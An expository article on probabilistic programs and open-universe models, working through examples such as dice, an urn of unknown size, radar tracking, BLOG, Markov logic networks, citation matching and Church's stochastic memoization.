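# Probabilistic programs as models of open-ended worlds

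## What is a probabilistic program, and what makes a world open-ended?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices and that people read as a description of the worlds it could generate. An ordinary program computes an output from its inputs, but people usually use a probabilistic program to infer which random choices probably led to an observed output. Statisticians fit models to data with such programs, and some cognitive scientists have proposed them as an account of human concepts. Their most unusual property is that a few lines of code can describe worlds whose contents nobody has listed in advance.

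### Three dice that sum to 13

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a very small example in his 2015 survey *Unifying Logic and Probability*. A program rolls three six-sided dice, and the sum turns out to be 13. What is the probability that the second die is even? Stripped of any particular language's notation, the program looks like this:

```
first  = roll a six-sided die
second = roll a six-sided die
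third  = roll a six-sided die
observe that first + second + third = 13
return whether second is even
```

One run makes three random choices, and the record of them, say (4, 3, 6), is a trace. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices, 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216. The trace also determines a possible world, which is one complete way things could be. Russell defines a possible world as a formal object against which one can evaluate the truth of any assertion. In the world (4, 3, 6), the assertion "the second die is even" is false. Here the trace and the world are the same because the world contains only the dice. In a bigger program, the world is whatever the program builds from the choices in the trace. The whole procedure, which produces a world step by step along with the data someone observes in it (here the sum), is a generative model.

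There are 216 worlds before the observation and 21 after it. Those 21 are spread unevenly over the values of the second die:

| Second die | What the other two must sum to | Worlds left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1/21 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 2/21 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3/21 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4/21 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5/21 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6/21 |

The even rows hold 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 worlds, so the answer is 12/21, or about 57%, up from 50% before we knew the sum. It rises because a total of 13 is above the average of 10.5, which favours high rolls, and the highest face is even.

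Conditioning means keeping only the worlds that fit the evidence and rescaling their probabilities so they sum to one again. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which here is (12/216) / (21/216). Inference is the computation that carries out conditioning, exactly or approximately.

In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), van de Meent, Paige and colleagues treat the "observe" line as the mark of a probabilistic program. Almost every programming language can produce random numbers, but ordinary languages lack a construct for conditioning and an evaluator that carries it out. One of their examples uses captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. A programmer writes code that picks a random string and draws a distorted picture of it, then conditions that code on a real captcha image. The result is a probability for each string that could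 have produced the image. For one noisy picture, inference left both "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY" plausible, and a person could not tell which was right either.

Listing every world works for three dice, but twenty dice have 6²⁰ worlds, about 3.7 quadrillion, and summing over every string a captcha might contain takes time exponential in the string's length. De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, use this method on a burglar-alarm example with four yes-or-no choices, adding up the six worlds that fit the evidence, and then drop it as infeasible for larger programs. The difficulty is that rescaling the surviving worlds means dividing by their total probability, P(B), and in general there is no shortcut for computing it.

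### A fixed list of variables

An older way to write down a generative model is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl developed. It has a list of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and, for each variable, a table of probabilities that depend only on its "parents", the variables with arrows into it. In Pearl's standard example, with Russell's numbers, a burglary has probability 0.003 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if both happen, 0.8 after a burglary alone, 0.4 after an earthquake alone, and 0.01 if neither happens.

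One can read the network as a machine that generates worlds. It samples the variables in order, parents before children: first Burglary, then Earthquake, then Alarm, using the row of the alarm's table that matches the first two results. The probability of a world is the product of the numbers used along the way:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A burglary with no earthquake and a ringing alarm thus has probability 0.003 × 0.998 × 0.8, or about 0.0024. Conditioning works as it did with the dice. Four of the eight worlds contain a ringing alarm, and together they have probability 0.0131. Those with a burglary account for 0.0024 of it, so the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.3% to about 18%. (In three cases out of four the alarm has rung for no reason at all.)

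So a Bayesian network is a restricted kind of probabilistic program. Every run samples the same variables, which the modeller has to list before the first run.

One cost of this is length. Russell compares how many pages the rules of chess would fill in three formalisms, assuming 32 pieces, 64 squares and about 100 moves:

| Formalism | Sample of the notation | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic (objects, relations, "for all" and "there exists") | On(color, piece, x, y, t) | 1 |
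| Propositional logic (separate true-or-false statements) | WhiteKingOnC4@Move12 | about 10⁵ |
| A table of transitions from each whole board to the next | one long string per board | about 10³⁸ |

These figures are orders of magnitude, but a simple count makes the middle one plausible. Twelve kinds of piece, 64 squares and 100 moves make 76,800 statements like "the white king is on c4 at move 12", and each needs its own rules. First-order logic is short because a single rule covers every piece, square and move. Bayesian networks are in the middle row with propositional logic because each variable has its own table. Russell cares about length because concise models are easier to learn.

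A loop can shorten a long model description. Early users of Bayesian networks who wanted to model alarms for a whole district used one to add the same variables for each house. But the resulting network still has a fixed set of variables, and someone has to supply the number of houses. Specifying the objects is no harder in chess, because everyone knows which pieces are on the board at the start.

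A Bayesian network has finitely many variables and fixed dependencies between them, which makes it a poor fit for tracking aircraft by radar. Each turn of the dish produces a set of blips. Three blips may be three aircraft, or two aircraft and a false alarm, or three aircraft with a fourth that the radar missed. A Bayesian network needs a variable for the position of each aircraft at each moment, but the number of aircraft is one of the things the operator wants to find out. The dependencies are also uncertain, because where a blip appears depends on the position of the aircraft that produced it, and nobody knows which aircraft that is. *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) presents radar tracking as a case that calls for a different formalism for these reasons.

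One workaround is to make room for, say, 100 aircraft and give each one an extra variable, Exists, that is true or false. Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, grant that this partly solves the problem. However, the modeller still has to list every object that could exist and design all the other tables so that aircraft for which Exists is false have no influence on anything. The numbering also creates many descriptions of the same situation. If three aircraft are in the sky, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ways to assign them to the 100 places. These problems may not matter for a small airfield, but the model is still a poor description of what the operator believes, because the operator never believed that there were 100 candidate aircraft.

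A program can avoid the list by creating objects as it runs. It draws a random number, then repeats "make an aircraft and give it a position" that many times. If a die sets the number, a trace contains between two and seven random choices. *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (2020) states that, unlike Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs do not assume a fixed number of random variables. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, say they capture "dynamic, unbounded and recursive structure". Both descriptions apply only to the more powerful languages. Van de Meent and colleagues begin with a deliberately limited language, without recursion, in which every program has finitely many variables and translates into a fixed network.

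### How many children does Bill have?

Logicians had a name for this difference long before anyone applied it to radar. Russell illustrates it with two facts: William's father is Bill, and Junior's father is Bill. In a database, these facts mean that Bill has two children, but in full first-order logic he could have any number from one to infinity.

The database's answer depends on two assumptions. Under the unique names assumption, different names refer to different objects, so William and Junior are two people. Under domain closure, only named objects exist, so Bill has no third child missing from the records. Together, these assumptions make a closed universe, in which every possible world contains the same objects. Without them, William and Junior may be the same child, and Bill may have any number of other children missing from the records. An open-universe model is a probability model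 that drops both assumptions, so its possible worlds differ in which objects exist and in what each name refers to.

Russell's next example shows how many more worlds an open universe allows. The language has two names, A and B, and one relation that may or may not hold between any two objects. A closed universe has two objects and therefore four ordered pairs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. An open universe also includes worlds with one object, where both names refer to it, worlds with three objects, at least one of them nameless, and worlds with more objects still. There are 2⁹ × 3² = 4,608 worlds with exactly three numbered objects. A probability model has to assign probabilities that sum to one across the worlds of every size.

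A model can allow for unknown facts without allowing for unknown objects. A standard probabilistic database gives probability zero to any fact it does not list. An earlier extension made unlisted facts possible, but only about a fixed, finite set of entities. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) adds an infinite supply of entities. In the radar case, the earlier extension would allow doubt about where flight 12 is, but not about whether there is a flight 13.

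### Three kinds of openness

The word "open-ended" covers at least three situations, which make very different demands on a model.

The mildest form of open-endedness is an unknown but limited number of objects. Russell extends the burglary model to a district with a random number of geological fault regions, from one to three, and a random number of houses in each, from zero to four. We can still count the possible worlds. A region with no houses has one arrangement of burglaries and alarms, a region with one house has four, and so on up to 256 for four houses, which makes 341 arrangements per region. An earthquake may or may not strike the region, which doubles that to 682. With one, two or three regions, the total is 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds. A closed-universe model with enough Exists variables could imitate this one, with the drawbacks already described.

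The number of objects in a world can also be unbounded. If the number of aircraft follows a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the probability of exactly k aircraft is e⁻⁵5ᵏ/k!, which is above zero for every k. Twenty or more aircraft turn up only about once in three million draws, but no finite list covers every possible number. Each of these worlds still has finitely many aircraft. Other models put infinitely many things into a single world, such as the position of an aircraft at every future moment. In *BLOG*, Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) designed a language for worlds that contain "varying and unbounded numbers of objects". *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* considers the objection that computers store finite numbers, so everything has a bound in the end. It replies that an idealised infinite domain is the more natural way to think, as it is in most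 of computer science. That seems right for writing models down, but whether a finite machine can reason with them is a separate question.

The hardest case is unknown kinds of object or variable. A radar model that allows only for aircraft and false alarms can infer a fourth aircraft but not a flock of birds, because no world it can generate has birds in it. However many blips arrive, it will explain the flock as some mixture of aircraft and noise. In 2007, Milch and Russell named inventing new properties, relations and types of object as an open problem. In principle, this case reduces to the previous one. Goodman and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general language can express generative models whose outputs are also generative models, so a program could treat which kinds of thing exist as one more random choice. In practice, this turns inference into a search through possible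 programs, and in 2015 Russell still thought that little was known about making that kind of learning computationally feasible.

### Models that nobody wrote

In all these examples a person wrote the model, but a neural network trained on text, video or game moves may come to contain one that nobody wrote. A learned world model is whatever inside a trained system represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, leave actions aside and offer a test for the representation of state. A network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified version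 of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the same thing directly from the input. They don't consider accurate prediction enough, because a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, and they see no use in calling the table a model of the game.

Their definition treats the simplified version of the world as a point in a vector space, which in an actual network has a fixed number of coordinates. This looks more like the Bayesian network's list than like a program that creates aircraft as it runs. But a vector can also encode structure that isn't visible in its individual coordinates, so the format doesn't settle whether networks trained on open-ended environments learn something like a program's reusable rules, which apply to however many objects appear, or a long list that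 fails once the world contains more than the list can cover.

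## How can a model be uncertain about which objects exist?

An open-universe model has to distribute a total probability of one over worlds with different numbers of objects, such as an empty sky, a sky with one aircraft and a sky with two. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a first-order probability logic, which attaches probabilities to sentences about objects and their relations. Such sentences usually leave more than one distribution possible. For example, if every researcher is brilliant with probability 0.3, the probability that two particular researchers are both brilliant can be anything from 0, if they are never both brilliant, to 0.3, if one is brilliant whenever the other is. Russell explains in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that, to specify a single distribution, Gaifman needed a probability for every sentence about named objects and constraints on infinitely many sentences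 asserting that something exists.

BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, avoids this by describing how to build a world. A Bayesian network builds a world by setting the values of a fixed list of variables. In BLOG, Milch and colleagues kept the steps that set values and added steps that put new objects into the world.

### An urn with an unknown number of balls

The standard first example is an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each blue or green. Someone draws a ball, writes down its colour, sometimes wrongly, and puts it back. Milch (2007), in *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, uses four draws and a Poisson distribution with mean 6 for the number of balls. With two draws and at most three balls, we can check everything by hand:

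```
1  type Color; type Ball; type Draw;
2  guaranteed Color Blue, Green;
3  guaranteed Draw Draw1, Draw2;
4  #Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
5  random Color TrueColor(Ball b) ~ TabularCPD[[0.5, 0.5]]();
6  random Ball BallDrawn(Draw d) ~ Uniform({Ball b});
7  random Color ObsColor(Draw d)
       ~ TabularCPD[[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]](TrueColor(BallDrawn(d)));
```

Line 1 declares the types, or the kinds of thing a world can contain. Lines 2 and 3 list the guaranteed objects, which exist in every world and are all distinct. These are two colours and two draws, but no balls.

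Line 4 is a number statement. It puts one, two or three balls into the world with equal probability. The symbol ~ means "is drawn from the distribution".

Lines 5 to 7 are dependency statements, which give objects their properties and relations. Each ball is blue or green with probability 0.5. Each draw picks one of the existing balls, all equally likely, so the set on the right of line 6 differs from world to world. The table in line 7 gives the chance of each written colour: 0.8 for the true one and 0.2 for the other. (In Milch's version the urn is empty about once in 400 worlds, and a draw then returns a special value, null.)

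This program has 360 possible worlds. With one ball, there are 2 colourings, 1 way to make the draws and 4 pairs of written colours, which gives 8 worlds. The same calculation gives 64 worlds for two balls and 288 for three. If both draws look blue, 90 worlds remain possible. We don't need to list them, because their probabilities depend on whether both draws took the same ball.

If they did, the ball is either blue and read correctly twice, or green and misread twice:

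0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34

If the two draws took different balls, each looks blue with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, independently of the other, so both look blue with probability 0.25. With n balls in the urn, the second draw takes the same ball as the first with probability 1/n. For two balls, the chance that both draws look blue is therefore ½ × 0.34 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.295. The last column of the table divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.305.

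| Balls | Prior | Same ball twice | Both look blue | Prior × both look blue | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.1133 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.295 | 0.0983 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.280 | 0.0933 | 0.306 |

Before the observation, the chance that both draws took the same ball is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611. Afterwards it is 0.611 × 0.34 / 0.305 = 0.681. If one draw had looked blue and the other green, it would have fallen only to 0.501, because one reading in five is wrong and a single ball can easily appear as two different colours. Two noisy colour readings therefore change the probabilities of how many objects there are and which observations concern the same one, although nobody has observed either directly.

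They don't tell us much, and the answer depends heavily on line 4. If every number of balls from 1 to 100 were equally likely, the chance of a repeated ball would be 0.052 before the observation and 0.069 after it. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic*, Carbonetto, Kisyński and colleagues (2012) object that in many domains a modeller has no reasonable basis for choosing such a distribution. They extend BLOG to make the number statement optional. In their example, someone draws candies from a box to find out how many colours there are. After N draws, the next candy has a new colour with probability α/(α + N). Otherwise it repeats an old colour, with probability proportional to how often that colour has come up. The draws therefore determine the number of colours.

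But the modeller still has to choose α. With α = 1, a hundred draws produce about 5 colours on average before anyone looks at the data, and with α = 10 they produce about 24. So the extension mostly makes the assumption about numbers less visible rather than removing it. Carbonetto and colleagues kept the number statement for cases where people know the number, such as the eight black pawns at the start of a chess game.

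### Objects that generate other objects

All the balls enter the urn in one step. Radar blips can't, because how many there are depends on where the aircraft are. Milch handles this with number statements that run once for each aircraft and each moment. With the names of the distributions changed for readability, they are:

```
#Aircraft ~ AircraftCount();
#Blip(Source = a, Time = t) ~ DetectionModel(State(a, t));
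#Blip(Time = t) ~ FalseAlarmCount();
```

The program samples how many aircraft there are and gives each one a position and velocity at each time step, starting at 0. The second line may produce a blip for aircraft a at time t, with a probability that depends on the aircraft's state. The third line adds the false alarms. Source and Time are origin functions, which link a blip to whatever generated it. The program sets them when it creates the blip. A false alarm has no source, so its Source is null.

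Recording each object's origin makes the probability of a world easy to define. Suppose there is one aircraft, which the radar detects with probability 0.9, and one false alarm occurs with probability 0.1. The screen shows a single blip. Either the radar detected the aircraft and there was no false alarm (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or it missed the aircraft and there was one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the world didn't record the blip's origin, both sequences of random choices would lead to the same world, and its probability would be the sum, 0.82. With ten aircraft and ten blips, the sum would have to cover 3,628,800 ways to pair them up, even before we allow for false alarms. If each blip includes its origin, different sequences lead to different worlds. Each world then has exactly one sequence, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices in that sequence.

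The operator still sees only a blip, so inference has to sum over the histories that could have produced it. Including origins in the model removes that sum from the definition of a world.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* shows how the bookkeeping works in the district of fault regions and houses, the model with 317,680,374 possible worlds. It needs two number statements:

```
#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
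#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4);
```

A house is identified by its type, its region and its number there, so the third house in region 2 is a different object from the third house in region 1. Russell builds one world with two regions, one house in each, no earthquakes, and a burglary only in the second house. Multiplying the choices in order gives

1/3 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.997 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0000397

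This leaves out the alarms, which the count of 317 million includes. If only the burgled house's alarm rings, we multiply by a further 0.99 × 0.8, which gives the complete world a probability of about 0.0000315.

Objects can also generate objects of their own type. Milch gives a population model in which each pair of a female and a male produces a random number of offspring, who can have offspring in turn. Each step adds finitely many individuals, but a world may contain infinitely many.

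A world can contain objects that leave no trace in the data, so we can ask how likely it is that an undetected aircraft is in the area. In the standard radar model, aircraft move independently, so the only evidence about an undetected one is that the radar has not picked it up. If objects affect each other's paths, the motion of the visible ones can reveal a hidden one. Russell's example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from the motion of Uranus.

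### When is there exactly one distribution?

The central theorem about BLOG is that every well-formed model defines exactly one probability distribution over its possible worlds. A well-formed model has no cyclic dependencies and no infinite chains of ancestors.

A cycle of dependencies can allow many distributions or none. If lamp A copies lamp B and lamp B copies lamp A, both may be on with any probability, so many distributions fit. If A copies B and B does the opposite of A, none do. A receding chain has no cycle, but it can also fail to determine a single distribution. For example, if a lamp copies its own state from the moment before and there is no first moment, then "always on", "always off" and any mixture of the two all fit. The radar model avoids this problem because each aircraft gets a starting state at time 0.

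The ban on cycles applies only within each possible world. In another of Milch's examples, a hurricane will hit cities A and B in an unknown order. The second city prepares according to the damage in the first, and each city's damage depends on its own preparations. A diagram of these dependencies contains a cycle, because A's preparations affect A's damage, which affects B's preparations, then B's damage, then A's preparations again. But in any one world the hurricane reaches one city first, and that city's preparations don't depend on the other's damage. The model is therefore well-formed, and its answers make sense. If the first city suffers severe damage, the second has probably prepared well, and its probability of severe damage is 0.26. If the first city's damage is mild, that probability is 0.74.

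Milch and Russell use a Bayesian network whose arrows carry conditions, so each arrow is active only in worlds where its condition holds. An ordinary Bayesian network can't do this. The conditions also let a variable have infinitely many possible parents. For example, the text of a citation might depend on the title of any publication that could exist, but in each world it depends on only one title.

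No algorithm can decide for every BLOG model whether it is well-formed, but simple tests on the program's text can guarantee it for some models. Milch's formal results covered only models without real-valued variables. They therefore did not apply to the radar model, whose positions and velocities are real numbers, though the software could run it.

### Markov logic and the unread paper

Markov logic networks are a popular alternative that uses weighted first-order formulas instead of building worlds in steps. Each time an instance of a formula holds in a world, the world's score is multiplied by a factor that depends on the formula's weight. Dividing a world's score by the total score of all worlds gives its probability. Since worlds aren't built in any order, dependencies can be cyclic. For example, the rule that if one person likes another, the second probably likes the first is easy to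 write in a Markov logic network but awkward in BLOG.

The difficulty comes when the number of objects changes. Milch and Russell consider researchers who are brilliant with probability 0.2. A brilliant researcher's paper gets accepted with probability 0.8, and anyone else's with probability 0.3. Suppose a learning algorithm sees only researchers with one paper each. It may settle on these factors for each pair of a researcher and a paper:

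| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Not brilliant | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

This is correct for one paper. If we add a second paper by the same researcher, without knowing the outcome of either, the factors apply twice. "Brilliant" then scores 0.2² = 0.04 against 0.8² = 0.64 for "not brilliant", and the probability of brilliance drops from 0.2 to about 0.06. With ten papers it is about one in a million, even though all the outcomes are still unknown. In a model built from conditional probabilities, each paper with an unknown outcome contributes a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 if the researcher is brilliant and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 if not, so the probability stays at 0.2.

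Russell repeated the objection in 2015, writing that irrelevant objects can change a Markov logic network's predictions arbitrarily. Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik, who work on learning such models from data (statistical relational learning), called this incorrect in a letter to Communications of the ACM. They argued that Markov logic can express every first-order Bayesian network and so need not have any problem that Bayesian networks avoid. Russell's published response addressed several of their other complaints but not this one.

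The letter is right about what Markov logic can express. In the example, extra papers would do no harm if the factors were 0.2 and 0.8 on the researcher and 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on the papers. But these factors give the same probabilities as the bad ones whenever each researcher has one paper, so a learning algorithm cannot use one-paper data to choose between them.

Later work in the field treats this as a real problem. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, report that most methods for learning the weights ignore the number of objects, which often leads to extreme probabilities when that number changes. They rescaled the weights according to the number of objects and got significantly higher accuracy on a standard test about friendship and smoking. *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) shows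 a drawback of rescaling in a network that can behave in three different ways as the number of objects n grows. Arbitrarily small changes to the weights can switch the network from one behaviour to another. Dividing the weights by n always leads to the same one of the three, but then the weights no longer matter in the limit. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (2025) shows a related problem with a formula that caps how many neighbours each point in a graph may have. Even if a learned weight makes nearly all graphs of one size respect the cap, it doesn't follow that larger graphs will.

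Russell's warning still holds for learned weights eleven years later, although his critics were right about expressive power. Generative models can have the same problem. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) describes Jaeger and Schulte's finding that, in several formalisms, the number of objects leaves inference unaffected only under very restrictive conditions. For example, if a BLOG model made the chance of an epidemic depend on the total number of sick people, a formula fitted to a village could fail in a city. BLOG prevents irrelevant objects, such as unread papers, from affecting inference, but a badly chosen rule for combining many relevant objects can still cause errors.

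A modeller can also add uncertainty about the number of objects from outside the model. In *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, Braun and Möller (2020) start from a template with no fixed population and attach a distribution over population sizes. In one example, the distribution covers up to 2,000 people and peaks at 500. They assume that the template describes the relations accurately at any population size, which is doubtful when its weights are learned.

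### A hundred textbooks by Russell and Norvig

Around 2002, CiteSeer, a search engine for scientific papers, listed more than 100 distinct artificial intelligence textbooks that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had supposedly published in or near 1995. It had extracted them from about 1,000 citations, nearly all of which presumably referred to the same book. Identity uncertainty is not knowing whether two observations or names refer to the same object. It also arises because different people can share a name, such as the David Lowe who works on computer vision and the one who works on quantum field theory.

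Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, treated the citations much like draws from an urn. There is an unknown number of papers, with titles and authors. Each citation picks a paper at random, and its author then writes the details down, perhaps abbreviating a first name, dropping a letter or changing a word. Before anyone reads the text, the probability that k citations refer to m different papers out of n, in one particular grouping, is

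n × (n − 1) × … × (n − m + 1) / nᵏ

If there are n papers, two random citations refer to the same one with probability n/n² = 1/n, as with the balls. With 1,000 papers, this probability is 0.001.

Titles are much better evidence than colours. Two blue readings were only 0.34/0.25 = 1.36 times as likely from one ball as from two. Suppose a given title has a one-in-a-billion chance of belonging to a random paper, and people copy titles perfectly. Two citations with that title are then a billion times as likely if they refer to one paper as to two, which turns odds of 999 to 1 against a match into about a million to 1 in favour. Spelling mistakes weaken the evidence by an amount that depends on the model of how people make them.

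A computer can't try every grouping, since even ten citations can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Pasula and colleagues used a random search that repeatedly splits and merges groups. They tested it on four hand-labelled sets of citations, counting a paper as correct only if the system found all its citations and added no others. The comparison was their own implementation of CiteSeer's phrase-matching method. Milch and Russell (2012), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, later ran a similar but simpler model in the general BLOG software, and Carbonetto and colleagues tried their version without a number statement. The table gives the percentage of papers each method got wrong:

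| Citation set | Citations | Phrase matching | Pasula's model | BLOG software | No number statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 349 | 6 | 3 | 4.4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement | 406 | 21 | 6 | 22.0 | 16 |
| Reasoning | 514 | 14 | 4 | 11.3 | 11 |
| Constraint | 295 | 11 | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |

Russell summarises the improvement over CiteSeer as two to three times fewer errors. Set by set, it ranges from 1.6 to 3.5 times.

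Leaving open which papers exist can't explain all of that, because the BLOG model did the same and was slightly less accurate than phrase matching on one set. Milch and Russell attribute the gap to the earlier system's better models of names and citation formats and its more finely tuned search. When they coded their simpler model by hand, its accuracy was about the same as in BLOG, so using the general language seems to have made little difference to accuracy. Carbonetto and colleagues cite a rival method that learned to group citations directly, without modelling how people write them. Its error rates were 3, 6, 6 and 5%, about as good as Pasula's. For grouping citations, then, an open-universe model was one good option among several. It can also be used to infer things that grouping alone doesn't provide, such as an author's full name pieced together from citations of several papers, or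 the probability that a researcher has written a paper nobody in the collection cites.

Pasula and colleagues also ran their system on citations of Russell and Norvig's textbook. It grouped most of them correctly, but where several citations shared the same unlikely mistakes, it treated them as citations of a separate book. People copy references from each other's papers, but the model had no way to represent copying. It assumed that everyone makes mistakes independently, which made a second book with an odd title more probable than several people making the same odd error by chance.

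## How can a short program describe infinitely many objects?

BLOG has special statements for adding objects to a world. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2008) introduced Church, a programming language that gets the same effect from ordinary functions instead. They named it after Alonzo Church, the logician who invented the lambda calculus, in which every computation consists of making functions and applying them to inputs.

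The stochastic lambda calculus adds a fair random choice between two expressions to the lambda calculus. Goodman and colleagues state in their chapter on the language of thought that expressions in this calculus can represent any computable probability distribution. For example, a program can use fair coin flips to produce an event with probability 1/3. It generates the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 one at a time and compares them with the digits of 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. The program stops at the first digit where the two numbers differ and returns "true" if the random number is smaller. The probability of returning "true" is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3.

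### Sampling and conditioning

To evaluate an expression in Church is to draw one sample from the distribution it describes. Evaluating `(flip 0.7)` gives "true" 70% of the time. Functions can call themselves, so short definitions can have infinitely many possible results. One such function flips a fair coin, returns 0 on tails, and on heads returns 1 plus the result of calling itself again. It returns 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. (Church requires that a program halt with probability one, which this one does.)

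Conditioning uses a procedure called query, which takes a program and a condition and draws a sample from the runs that satisfy the condition. Functions and programs are values in Church, so a programmer can write query in Church itself. The simplest version runs the program repeatedly until the condition holds, then returns the result. Suppose we call the coin function twice and learn that the two results add up to less than four. Both results are 0 in 1/4 of all runs, and 13/16 of runs meet the condition, so the probability that both are 0 rises from 25% to 4/13, or about 31%. There are infinitely many possible pairs of results, but each run produces only one of them. This method becomes impractically slow when the evidence is improbable, and Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues also built a faster approximate one.

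### A coin that remembers

If a program memoizes a fair coin, the first call stores its result and the second looks it up, so the two calls always agree instead of agreeing half the time. Programmers have long used memoization to save time. It changes nothing else in a program without randomness, but in a random program it also changes the distribution of results. Kaddar and Staton illustrate this in *A model of stochastic memoization and name generation in probabilistic programming* (2023) with a function f that returns a random number between 0 and 1. Calling f(0), f(1) and f(0) again might give 0.43, 0.01 and 0.72. If f is memoized, the third result has to be 0.43.

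This is how Church gives lasting properties to objects that nobody has listed. Goodman and colleagues use eye colour as their example:

```
(define eyecolor (mem (lambda (x) (if (flip) 'blue 'brown))))
```

The `lambda` part is a function that takes any person x and picks blue or brown at random. Without `mem`, Bob's eyes could change colour each time the program looked them up. With `mem`, Bob keeps the colour he got the first time, and so does anyone else whose name comes up later. The line doesn't list the people or specify how many there are, so it works for three people or three million.

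Memoized functions can also call each other. In a second version, a person has a random eye colour with probability 0.1, and otherwise copies the mother's or the father's with equal probability. The parents get their colours in the same way. The definition has no first generation, but the search through Bob's ancestors has a 0.1 chance of stopping at each person, so finding his eye colour involves ten people on average, including Bob. If Bob's eyes are blue and his parents have no ancestors in common, there is a 0.45 chance that he copied his mother, so the probability that her eyes are blue is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725.

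Formally, `mem` draws a value for every possible input at once, which usually means infinitely many values. In practice, a computer draws each value when the program first needs it and stores it in a table. The two descriptions give the same probabilities because values the program never uses don't affect the result.

The mathematics gets harder when the inputs are real numbers, because a memoized coin then amounts to a separate coin for every point on a line. Kaddar and Staton explain that traditional probability theory cannot accommodate such functions together with everything else these languages allow, so it was unclear whether a programmer could safely reorder lines that use the same table. They proved that reordering is safe in a small language with a restricted class of memoized functions that includes coins.

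### Breaking a stick

Eye colours come from a fixed list of two. Often the list itself is unknown, as when a biologist sorts animals into species without knowing how many species there are. Each animal needs a species that stays the same, different animals must be able to share one, and there must always be room for another. The Dirichlet process meets all three requirements. Church needs only a few lines for it, given here in plainer notation:

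```
1  DP(alpha, draw):
2      share = mem(function of k: sample from Beta(1, alpha))
3      value = mem(function of k: draw())
4      return a function: value(pick(share, 1))

5  pick(share, k):
6      if flip(share(k)): return k
7      otherwise: return pick(share, k + 1)
```

Line 1 takes a positive number alpha, called the concentration, and a function `draw` that produces a new value whenever the program calls it. For the biologist, `draw` could generate a new species.

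Line 2 describes how to break a stick of length 1 into infinitely many pieces. For each k it draws a fraction between 0 and 1, which is the share of the remaining stick that becomes piece k. With alpha = 1 every fraction is equally likely. If the first three fractions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pieces have lengths 0.4, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.09 of the stick is left for all the others. In general,

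length of piece k = share(k) × (1 − share(1)) × … × (1 − share(k − 1))

A larger alpha makes the fractions smaller, which spreads the stick over more pieces.

Line 3 attaches a value to each piece. Line 4 returns a new function, and each call to that function picks a piece and returns its value.

Lines 5 to 7 pick a piece. Starting at piece 1, the program flips a coin weighted by that piece's share, stops if it lands heads and otherwise moves on to the next piece. The chance of stopping at piece k equals its length. A call examines an average of 1 + alpha of the infinitely many pieces, or two when alpha = 1.

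The program needs both uses of `mem`. Without the one in line 2, the stick would break differently at every call. Without the one in line 3, piece 1 would be a different species each time, and no two animals would ever share a species.

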